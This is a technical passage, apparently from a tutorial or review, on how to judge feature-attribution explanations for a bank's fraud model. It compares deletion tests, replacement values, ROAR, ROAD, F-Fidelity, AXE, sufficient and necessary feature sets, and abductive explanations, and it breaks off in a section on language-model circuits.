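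The test's result also depends on the scale of the output. If a model adds up contributions to the log-odds and reports a probability, removing a feature that contributes 3 takes a customer with log-odds of 6 from a probability of 0.998 to 0.953. The same removal takes a customer with log-odds of 1 from 0.73 to 0.12. On a curve drawn in probabilities, the feature would hardly seem to matter for the first customer. At OCBC, where the attributions are in log-odds, an analyst could run the whole test on that scale, with the threshold of 0.8 converted to log-odds of 1.39.

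Some metrics ignore the size of the change. Eisenberg and colleagues use the rank correlation between the number of features removed and the total fall in the predicted class's probability. The correlation is high if the probability falls consistently, even if slowly. Customer A would get a correlation of 1 in all six orders, including the reversed one, because every attribution is positive and every removal lowers the score. This metric can detect features with the wrong sign but not features in the wrong order.

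The removal test is also a poor measure of the quality of the model behind the explanation. When Eisenberg and colleagues simplified their model to a single linear rule for all rows, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 76.1%, while the deletion correlation rose from 0.530 to 0.610. They advise considering such metrics together with accuracy.

### Averaging over cases

The mean removal count may not describe any customer. For example, if nine customers have a count of 1 and one has a count of 33, the mean is 4.2 and the median is 1. Reporting the distribution avoids this problem.

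The average also depends on how the test treats cases without a usable result. Eisenberg and colleagues could use only 422 of the 500 predictions they explained for the deletion metric, and excluded the rest. Zhou and Shah instead give a case the maximum of 1 if the decision never changes, the same value as if it changes at the last removal. The decision would often stay the same for customers the bank did not flag, because removing features moves them towards the average customer, who isn't flagged either. It can change only if a removed feature was holding the score down. A fraud team should therefore average over flagged customers only, or at least report the two groups separately.

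The units of published averages also need checking. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency as average changes in a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Its comprehensiveness scores for heart disease go up to 1.82, so the reported numbers must be on some other scale.

### Replacement values

Tabular data has no blank value that every model accepts, so the test needs a replacement value for each removed feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out in a checklist for reporting explanations that the deletion curve depends on this replacement value as well as on the ranking.

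Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it works in the fraud model only because the columns are standardised. Suppose the bank stored spending in dollars, with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 500, and customer A spends 2,000. Replacing that with the mean lowers the score by 2.0, to 1.4. Replacing it with 0 puts the customer three standard deviations below average and lowers the score by 8.0, to −4.6. For account age in days, a zero would add evidence instead of removing it, because it would describe the newest account possible.

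The column mean is the most common replacement value for tables. Eisenberg and colleagues use it, as do Conti and colleagues, who concede that it may bias their results. The mean is a typical value for spending but not for a column of zeros and ones, where a mean of 0.3 matches no customer's value.

A better reason to use the mean is that the attributions may already depend on it. An attribution of 2.0 for spending level is relative to the average customer, so removing that feature should replace its value with the average. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that choosing the replacement separately from the explanation's baseline can bias the evaluation.

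Shuffling replaces the value in the cell with another customer's. The replacement is always a real value, but the result is random, so the test needs many draws. When spending level is drawn from the whole customer base, customer A's score is 1.4 plus twice the drawn value. The score averages 1.4, the same as when the mean is used. But if the column is normally distributed, 45% of the draws leave the score at 1.65 or more, so customer A loses the flag in only 55% of them, whereas using the mean always removes it. A removal count based on draws therefore needs a further rule, such as counting a change only if it happens in most draws.

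Drawing from similar cases takes replacement values only from customers who resemble this one in the remaining columns, so the edited row looks like a real customer. This method needs either enough similar customers or a model of how the columns vary together, and both are hard to get with 280 columns.

### Retraining without the feature

*RemOve And Retrain*, or ROAR, trains a new model on the edited rows instead of running the old one on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers. The procedure ranks the inputs of every example in the dataset, overwrites a given share of the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Because training is partly random, the procedure repeats it five times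 for each method and each share removed.

The new model has learned from edited inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it, but it is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose that the number of new payees predicts fraud almost as well as spending level does, but the original fraud model does not use it. Spending level is then a correct explanation of the original model. After retraining without spending level, the new model uses the number of new payees and stays almost as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data, which is useful for choosing columns but not for explaining why the original model raised a flag.

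Cai and colleagues think this mismatch explains one of ROAR's most surprising results, that many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings. They think negative attributions are much of the cause. If ROAR removes features in signed order, those with large negative attributions stay in the data, and the new model can learn from them. For customer E, for example, spending level would stay even though it has the largest effect on the score.

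Ranking by absolute size solves that problem but leaves information in redundant columns. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and measure a retrained model's accuracy. With 90% of an image removed, this version gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR on their example, which suggests that the explanation had found useful features after all. They also propose a variant that starts from the original model and updates only its last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it ran 100 times faster than full retraining and stayed closer to the original model.

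*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another weakness of ROAR in image data. The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer even when the pixels in it are gone. The same can happen in a table. Suppose spending level usually ranks first for fraudsters and account age for everyone else. After each person's top-ranked feature is replaced, most fraudsters have the replacement value in the spending column, and a new model can learn to recognise them by it.

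Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, which makes the removed area hard to detect. It needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the filling-in relies on properties of images. A table has no neighbouring pixels, so ROAD needs a new way to fill the gaps before it can be used on customer data.

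ROAD is still used for images. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied it to nine explanation methods for a model that detects burn scars in satellite images. Removing the most relevant inputs first ranked the methods in the same order as removing the least relevant first. ROAD was designed to produce this agreement, but agreement doesn't prove that the order is right. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished explanations without using the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved ROAR scores. The scores favoured blurry explanations, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD.

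### Inputs unlike any real data

The most common objection to removal without retraining is that the edited inputs resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

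Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between features affects permutation importance in a simulation with ten features and a known linear formula. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, so they should have tied. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the other features were independent. For each setting, they generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows, trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models, and computed permutation importance. With a correlation of 0, all three types of model gave the right ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

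A smaller simulation explains the error. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was an irrelevant column that had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. Where there was data, the random forest's output did not depend on feature 2. There was no training data where one feature was high and the other low, and there the output varied with both. Shuffling feature 2 moves many rows into those regions, so feature 2 appears important.

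The linear models avoided this problem because a straight line continues the same way outside the data. The same is true of the three-column fraud model, so its removal results are exact even when the edited row is unusual. OCBC's ensemble of decision trees doesn't extend this way, so its results for unusual rows may not be reliable.

Hase and colleagues reject a common version of this objection, that one cannot tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They argue that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity: replacing the features changed the output. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on its random starting weights and other design choices.

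One study compared five ways of removing random words from text, using ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa trained on two classification tasks. It treated higher accuracy after removal as a sign that the edited text was less strange to the model. Blocking the model's access to the words, or replacing them with a standard mask symbol, worked best. Replacing a word's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.5 percentage points worse. Drawing plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it is the method closest to drawing from similar cases. However, accuracy may be a poor measure of strangeness for this method, because replacing "great" with "dull" leaves a normal sentence but changes the right answer.

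### Training the model on edited inputs

One reply to the objection is to train the model on edited inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on edited text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the removed words almost stopped mattering.

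Explanation scores often got worse. When the researchers used the same search method to look for the best possible explanations, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Explanations of the ordinary models had apparently scored well because strange inputs easily pushed the models' confidence to an extreme. Published scores for such models may be too high for the same reason.

The bank would have to change its live model to use this method. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the model in place and fine-tune a copy for the evaluation. The copy learns from inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$. The evaluation then removes a random part of the explanation and never exceeds the same limit. If the explanation contains $s$ of the $d$ input features, the share of it that F-Fidelity removes is

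$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share the evaluator wanted to remove. With 280 columns and $\beta = 0.1$, no edited row would have more than 28 replacements. The random masks do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak the answer as ROAR's can.

To check their method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a reasonable explanation, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. A perfect evaluation would give a correlation of −1 between its scores and the amount of noise. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, for explanations from two methods when important parts are removed first.

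| Evaluation | SmoothGrad-Squared | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

With GradCAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations higher. Only F-Fidelity tended to rank the less noisy ones higher, though its ranking was far from perfect. All four evaluations ranked the explanations perfectly on one dataset of human movements, so the problem is not universal. The experiments covered images, time series and text but no tabular customer data, so how much a fraud team would gain is unknown.

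Zheng and colleagues also prove that their metric can find the right length for an explanation. As the list grows, the metric should rise until the list includes all the features in the most important tier, and later fall. The proof assumes that no number of lower-tier features can outweigh one from a higher tier. Customer D breaks this assumption, since five small features at 0.05 each together contribute more than one large feature at 0.2. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to customers like D, whose lists are the hardest to cut.

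### Using real rows only

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents AXE, a method that avoids edited rows. AXE takes the top few features of a customer's explanation and finds the customers who are closest on those features alone. It then uses the model's decisions for those neighbours to predict the model's decision for the original customer. If the listed features drive the decision, customers who are similar on them should mostly get the same one. The explanation method's score is the share of customers for whom this prediction is right.

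The case for AXE rests on an attack that exploits the artificial rows that SHAP and another popular method, LIME, generate. The attacker builds a model that decides by sex or race on real rows but behaves differently on the artificial ones, so the explanation names a harmless column. Rawal and colleagues recreated the attack on three datasets about credit and crime and checked whether each metric scored the correct explanation higher than the false ones. AXE did so in all ten comparisons. A metric that perturbs the important features failed in three, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven.

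In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) generalize this to the principle that an explanation's score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, perhaps for different reasons.

The principle has a drawback when columns are redundant. Suppose a table contains the same spending column twice, and one model uses the left copy while another uses the right. The two models give the same output on every real row. AXE finds the same neighbours whichever copy the explanation names, so it scores the right and wrong copies equally. Finding out which copy a model uses requires a row in which the copies differ, and no real customer has one. An analyst therefore needs artificial inputs to learn which column a model depends on, but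 not to predict the model's decisions.

### Removing one of two correlated columns

When columns are correlated, replacing a value in one of them can create an impossible row, even if every value in the row is ordinary. Suppose a customer spent $5,000 last month, including one payment of $4,000. Replacing the total with the column mean of $1,500 produces a row in which the largest payment exceeds the total. Checking each column separately would not reveal the problem, because $1,500 is a normal total.

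Filling in the total from similar customers avoids this, but it can undo the removal. Customers whose largest payment is about $4,000 usually have high totals, so the filled-in total will be close to the original.

In a linear model, the size of both effects is easy to calculate. Suppose the bank splits spending level into two columns with a correlation of 0.95, each with a weight of 1.0. Customer A has a value of 1 in both, so the score is still 3.4. The table shows the effect of removing one column.

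| Way of removing one spending column | Average score for customer A |
|---|---|
| Column mean | 2.40 |
| Random draw from the column | 2.40 |
| Draw from customers with a similar value in the other spending column | 3.35 |
| Retraining without the column | 3.35 |

Replacing the column's value with the mean removes its full contribution of 1.0 but leaves the two columns one standard deviation apart. If the columns are normally distributed, only about one customer in 600 has a gap that large. Drawing the value from similar customers instead gives an expected value of 0.95, so the score barely changes. Retraining gives the same result because the new model increases the weight on the remaining column from 1.0 to 1.95. In a linear model, drawing from similar customers and retraining both measure what the missing column adds to the others, which is very little for a near-copy.

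None of these options both gives a believable row and removes the spending information, because the other column still contains it. Both columns have to be removed together. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every redundant variable has been removed.

Redundancy also affects how well the test separates good rankings from bad ones. *TempShap* (2026) compared rankings of the inputs to time-series forecasts, replacing removed inputs with the mean. One ranking scored each input by the effect of removing it alone, and another used a form of Shapley value, which also counts an input's effect when others are missing. The Shapley ranking did better for every combination of dataset and model. But on a dataset with one dominant feature and little redundancy, all the methods nearly tied.

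### Rankings found by search

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model, the input and the ranking of the features, so a computer can search for the ranking with the best score without using an explanation method. Zhou and Shah used a beam search to look for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a model that classifies film reviews. The search tries every feature in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, tries every remaining feature in the next place, and continues until the ranking is complete.

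| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Hase and colleagues had found something similar when they fixed the number of model runs, usually at 1,000 per explanation. Even a random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. In a supplement to their paper, their best method almost matched an exhaustive search on short sentences, with a comprehensiveness of 56.28 against the true optimum of 56.29.

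For some metrics, a known explanation method is already optimal. Zhou and Shah prove that ranking words by the effect of removing each one alone gives the best possible result on a test that removes only the top word. Rawal and colleagues point out more generally that a metric based on artificial changes to the input determines its own ideal explanation method, and that LIME and SHAP are ideal for particular changes. If SHAP scores best on a metric that replaces features with their means, this may be partly because SHAP used the same replacement.

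Researchers disagree about what this means for the metrics. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts a metric as the definition of a good explanation should use the ranking that maximises it. They found little sign that their search had merely exploited the metric. Its rankings also did well on average on other metrics and were competitive in tests with known answers. Cai and colleagues agree with critics that such a search finds the edits that change the output most, which need not reflect how the model reached its original output. Scores dropped after Hase and colleagues trained their models on edited text, which supports the critics because it suggests that search benefits from unfamiliar inputs. Good results on film reviews don't rule out the same problem in tables with many correlated columns.

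The search is still useful for interpreting other scores because it gives a practical upper limit, just as random order gives a lower one. On the film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness score is 89% of the way from random order to beam search, SHAP's is 75% and that of plain gradients is 21%. These percentages are much more informative than a raw score, such as 0.612 for SHAP.

A search can also show whether a high removal count comes from a poor ranking or from the model itself. The lowest count any order can achieve is the size of the smallest necessary set. Customer D's count of 33 is already the minimum, while customer A's reversed ranking has a count of 3 and the minimum is 1. With 280 columns, checking each feature alone takes 280 runs of the model, checking every pair takes 39,060, and checking every set of three takes about 3.6 million. Larger sets need a shortcut such as beam search.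 A very small set found by searching is worth checking, because the search may have found an impossible row on which the model behaves oddly.

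## What an unchanged output shows

Suppose an analyst removes the top-ranked features, the model still flags the customer, and the analyst concludes that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The edit removed the information in the top-ranked features.
2. The output did not change.
3. If those features had driven the output, removing them would have changed it.

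Any of the three premises can be false. Removing spending level lowers customer C's score from 4.2 to 2.0, and the customer stays flagged even though the ranking is correct. The second premise is only partly true here, because the decision stayed the same but the score fell by more than half. The third is false because night-time share is enough for a flag by itself.

The third premise assumes that a good explanation lists necessary features. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that, under the common evaluation measures, the top features should be both necessary and sufficient. Customer C's spending level is sufficient but not necessary.

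### Necessary and sufficient sets

If the replacement values are fixed, removing a set of features is the same edit as keeping only the others. The set is therefore necessary exactly when the other features are not sufficient. If the decision does not change after the removal, the remaining features are sufficient, given those replacement values. The analyst cannot conclude from this whether the removed features are sufficient too.

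The preservation check distinguishes Customer C from Customer D. Customer C's one-feature list passes it, so this customer has two separate grounds for a flag and the explanation gives one of them. Customer D's five-feature list fails both checks, so it is too short to account for the decision.

### Five accounts of an unchanged output

At least five different things can leave a decision unchanged, and each has its own test.

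| Account | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking is wrong | Remove other sets of the same size | Some of them change the decision |
| The remaining features suffice by themselves | Keep only the listed features, then replace every feature | The listed features alone keep the decision, and the fully replaced row loses it |
| The score was far above the threshold | Look at the score, not the decision | The score falls clearly but stays above the threshold |
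| Removal pushes towards the class already predicted | Replace every feature | The decision is still the same |
| The replacement value kept the information | Try other ordinary replacement values | The score hardly moved before and moves a lot now |

Customer A's reversed ranking is an example of a wrong ranking. Removing account newness first leaves the flag in place, but removing spending level instead would remove the flag.

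Shapley values can also produce a ranking in which removing the top features changes nothing. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with three features whose output is 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1, regardless of the other two. For one row where feature 1 equals 1, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. An analyst who replaced features in order of absolute score would start with feature 3 and then feature 2, and the output would stay at 1. Feature 1 scores zero because knowing its value sometimes raises the expected output and sometimes lowers it, depending on which other features are known, and the weighted changes cancel. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. The scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average output of 17/12,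 but they don't identify which feature could change this prediction.

Sufficient remaining features and a high score can both explain the same unchanged decision, as they do for customer C. In a linear model with a baseline of 0 and no negative attributions, two sets with no features in common can each suffice only if the score is at least twice the threshold, or 3.3 here. Customer D's five features are an example of a high score without sufficiency. Removing them lowers the score by exactly 1.0, the sum of their attributions, so the attributions are accurate even though the decision stays the same. If the model reports probabilities, the analyst should look for this fall in the log-odds.

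Removing features moves the score towards the predicted class mostly for customers the bank did not flag. Suppose customer F is identical to customer A except that F spends half a standard deviation less than average. F's attributions are −1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, for a score of 0.4. Replacing F's spending with the mean raises the score only to 1.4, and no combination of removals reaches 1.65. Giving F the same spending level as A raises the score to 3.4 and changes the decision.

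Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, turned this kind of swap into a score for each feature. They take a reference row $r$, write its value of feature $j$ into rows that received the other decision, and count how many switch. For necessity, they change feature $j$ in a row and count how often the decision changes:

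$$\text{sufficiency}_j = \frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x_k \text{ with } x_{kj} = r_j) = f(r)\bigr]$$

$$\text{necessity}_j = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_k \text{ with } x_{kj} = a_i) \neq f(x_k)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the number of reference rows, $K$ is the number of rows with the other decision, and $N$ is the number of rows tested for necessity. The changed values are $a_1, \dots, a_n$. On data about possible oil and gas deposits, features that LIME or SHAP ranked high did not always rank as high on necessity or sufficiency.

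Replacing a feature with a value close to the original preserves its information. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of replacing pixels in an image with black. This changes bright pixels a lot but barely changes a dark-coloured dog, so the test favours explanations that leave the dog out. The same problem occurs in tabular data with Customer B's spending level of 0.1. A method that ranks features by weight puts spending level first, but replacing it with the mean leaves a score of 1.8, and the flag stays. Replacing it with −0.1, which is just as ordinary a value, gives 1.6 and removes the flag.

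Hsieh and colleagues avoid replacement values by looking for the smallest change to a set of features $S$ that changes the decision:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \text{ and } \delta \text{ is zero outside } S$$

A good explanation should have a small $\epsilon^*$ for the listed features and a large one for the rest. With Euclidean distance, the values for customer A are 0.88 for spending level and 1.75 for the other two features together. For customer B they are 0.18 and 0.35, so spending level does just as well for B, although it contributed only 0.2 to the score. The measure depends on how sensitive the model is to a feature, which differs from how much the feature contributed.

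### The maximum of two columns

In a linear model, a high score is what makes one feature dispensable. Other models can make a feature dispensable at any score. Suppose that

$$\text{score} = \max(\text{sum}, \text{median})$$

where the two inputs are the standardised sum and median of a customer's payments. Both are 1 for this customer, and the baseline is 0 for both. Removing the sum leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing the median leaves 1 as well. Removing both leaves 0. Each column is sufficient, neither is necessary, and together they are necessary.

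In the Shapley calculation, whichever column goes in first adds 1 and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_{\text{sum}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

The median also gets 0.5. These values are correct, but so are the same values for two very different models.

| Model | Score with both columns | Score with one | Score with neither | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
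| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing one column leaves the maximum unchanged, halves the mean and reduces the minimum to 0. An analyst cannot predict from the attributions alone which of these will happen. For the maximum, the unchanged output is a true and useful finding about the model, and no reason to doubt the attributions.

The alternative scores that Létoffé and colleagues propose do not solve this problem. They use the Shapley formula but set $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features get a score of zero and relevant ones do not. But if both columns can only be 0 or 1, all three models in the table still give scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

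Camburu and colleagues recount two earlier disagreements about such functions. In Lundberg and Lee's user study, participants divided a payment among three people who had scored 5, 4 and 0. The payment depended on the highest score. Participants gave the three people 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee do not report how many participants there were or what instructions they received. For the minimum of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The inventors of Integrated Gradients wrote that preferring one answer over the other is subjective.

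### Two correct explanations of a film review

Camburu and colleagues argue that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation. Their main example is a made-up model that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

| Review | Score | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
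|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | nice |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | very, good |

In the first review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it goes in first and 0.1 if "good" is already there, for an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it goes in first and nothing if "nice" is already there, for an average of 0.3. The minimal sufficient subset leaves out "good" because the model checks for it only when "nice" is absent.

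The two explanations differ more for the second review. "Nice" gets about three times the Shapley value of "very", but the minimal sufficient subset includes "very" and not "nice". When "good" is removed, the model uses "nice" instead and returns 0.7. Removing both words of the subset also gives 0.7. If 0.5 or more counts as a positive review, the model still classifies the review as positive after the entire subset is removed.

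The explanations differ because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over many partial versions of the review, while a minimal sufficient subset contains just enough words to reproduce the full review's score. "Nice" therefore gets Shapley credit for the versions in which "very good" is incomplete. The subset also depends on what counts as the same output. If only the positive decision has to stay the same, either "nice" or "good" is enough on its own, and "very" is not needed.

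Each type of explanation omits information about redundancy. The values 0.4 and 0.3 don't show whether the model needs both words or whether one makes the other redundant. The subset shows that "nice" is enough, but not that "good" would also be enough without it.

A minimal sufficient subset can also omit evidence that cancels out. Another invented model adds up the opinions in a beer review with an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6). The model uses all three opinions, but the minimal sufficient subset is only "amazing" and "appearance", because smell and taste cancel. The Shapley values include the other words, but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, even though the model treats the two aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues suggest using both types of explanation together, which in this case would let a reader work out that smell and taste cancel.

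### Searching for sufficient subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, give a simple search method that only needs to run the model:

1. Start with the full row and replace the feature whose removal leaves the score highest.
2. Repeat with the remaining features until none are left, and record the order.
3. Restore features to the empty row, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
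4. Remove this subset from the original row and search the remaining features in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold.

Applied to the first four customers with the column mean as the replacement value, the method gives these results:

| Customer | Sufficient subsets | Score of the features left over |
|---|---|---|
| A | Spending level | 1.4 |
| B | Night-time share and newness | 0.2 |
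| C | Spending level; night-time share | 0 |
| D | A set of 18 features; a set of 33 features | 0.7 |

Customer D's set of 18 is a correct explanation of the flag, but removing it leaves 2.35, which is still enough to flag the customer. An analyst who expected the decision to change would wrongly reject the explanation. Removing all the subsets together does change the decision, and Carter and colleagues prove that it always will unless the subsets together include every feature. Their collection of subsets therefore passes the deletion check even when no single subset does.

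The method can return several subsets because separate groups of features may each be enough for the model to make the same decision. For the maximum of sum and median, it returns each column as its own subset, while for the minimum it returns one subset containing both. It returns no subset if the average row already gets the same decision, as for customer F, because Carter and colleagues think it is hard to say what in a row is responsible for a default decision.

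With 280 columns, one backward pass takes about 39,000 model runs. The method also misses some subsets because they cannot overlap. Camburu and colleagues point out that in the review "Tastes good, refreshing", the word "Tastes" with either adjective is enough for the taste score. Once the search assigns "Tastes" to one subset, it cannot find the other.

Carter and colleagues also compared their subsets with top-ranked lists from other methods, using a neural network that rates beer reviews. Lists of the same length often fell far short of the threshold. This would not happen in a linear model, where the features with the largest contributions always form the smallest sufficient set. In a neural network, the top-ranked words can fall short as a set because their effects depend on one another.

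Adding a feature to a sufficient set can also destroy its sufficiency. Customer E's night-time share alone scores 1.92, but adding the low spending level lowers the score to −0.08. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) therefore defines a stricter property, super-sufficiency, which requires every larger set containing the explanation to preserve the output too.

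### Sufficient for which other values?

So far, a sufficient set has only had to keep the decision when the other features take their mean values. Logic-based methods require much more. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take:

$$\text{for every row } y: \quad y_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f(x)$$

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe an abductive explanation as an answer to "Why?", whereas a contrastive explanation answers "Why not?". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while the other features stay the same.

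Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For the maximum, the only contrastive explanation is sum and median together, so either column alone is an abductive explanation. For the minimum, each column alone is a contrastive explanation, so the abductive explanation needs both.

For customer A, the size of the answer depends on how strict the definition is. In the table, the random draws use independent, normally distributed inputs, and the guarantee covers inputs between −3 and 3.

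| What the other features may be | Smallest sufficient set for customer A |
|---|---|
| Their mean values | Spending level |
| Random draws, with the flag surviving at least 90% of the time | Spending level and night-time share |
| Any possible value | All three features |

The flag survives 64% of random draws when only spending level is fixed, and 97% when night-time share is fixed too. It is guaranteed only when all three features are fixed, because an extreme value of any one of them can remove it. This is true even of newness, although the flag easily survives, at 2.8, when newness is replaced with its mean. An unchanged decision after one replacement is therefore weak evidence that the feature could not have changed it.

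In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) use the random-draw version for models that recognise 3D shapes. They replace the omitted regions of a shape with patches from real data and accept the regions they kept if the prediction stays the same often enough. They say the result depends on the replacement method and the chosen pass rate. The worst-case guarantee does not depend on these choices, but it can require a lot of computation for a large model.

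Decision trees are an exception, because Izza and colleagues give fast algorithms for finding minimal explanations of them. A row's path through a tree often includes more checks than are needed to explain the output. Suppose a tree first checks column 1 and returns "yes" if it is 1, and otherwise returns "yes" only if column 2 is 1. A row with the values 0 and 1 goes through both checks, but column 2 alone guarantees the answer, so removing column 1 leaves the output unchanged even though the tree read it. Izza and colleagues found such redundant checks in trees built by different learning algorithms and in textbook examples.

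### When some combinations are impossible

The guarantee above also covers rows that could never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) requires it to hold only for possible rows, which can change the explanations in three ways.

Explanations can become shorter when the value of one feature restricts the value of another. Suppose a model answers "yes" if either of two columns is 1, and "no" otherwise. If both are 0, the explanation for "no" needs both columns. But if column 1 can be 1 only when column 2 is 1, then a 0 in column 2 is enough, because column 1 must be 0 too.

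Constraints between features can create new explanations that name features the model does not use. If a model reads only column 1, a constraint between the columns can make a 0 in column 2 a sufficient explanation as well. Suppose a bank's model flags anyone who spent over $4,000 last month. A single payment of $4,500 guarantees the flag, even if the model reads only the monthly total. Removing the largest-payment column would leave the output unchanged and show that the model does not use it, although the payment is a logically sound explanation for the flag.

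A single prediction can also have many explanations. Cooper and Amgoud construct a model that uses only one column, and that column is 1 exactly when about half or more of the other columns are 1. With 11 columns all equal to 1, the prediction has 253 minimal explanations, and 252 of them contain only columns that the model never uses.

One method shortens the list of minimal explanations by preferring those that apply to more of the possible rows. If a model outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant, the output for a pregnant woman has two minimal explanations, "woman" and "pregnant". The method keeps "woman" because it covers every case that "pregnant" does and more. Finding an explanation takes much more computing time when the method has to account for constraints like this one. Using only a sample of rows reduces that time, but the resulting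 explanations may not be consistent with one another.

### Backup components in language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models face the same problem with components instead of input columns. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary. The researchers identified a circuit, a group of 26 attention heads that together produce this answer. Attention heads are components that move information between words. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's margin for the correct name over the wrong one.

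When Wang and colleagues simultaneously removed all the heads that copy the name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%, although those heads had seemed essential. Other heads copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model.

To show why a good match with the model's output is not enough, they imagine a model with two identical circuits joined by an OR, so that either produces the answer. A researcher who finds only one has a faithful explanation, meaning that it performs like the model, but an incomplete one. Their completeness test removes the same components from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares performance $F$:

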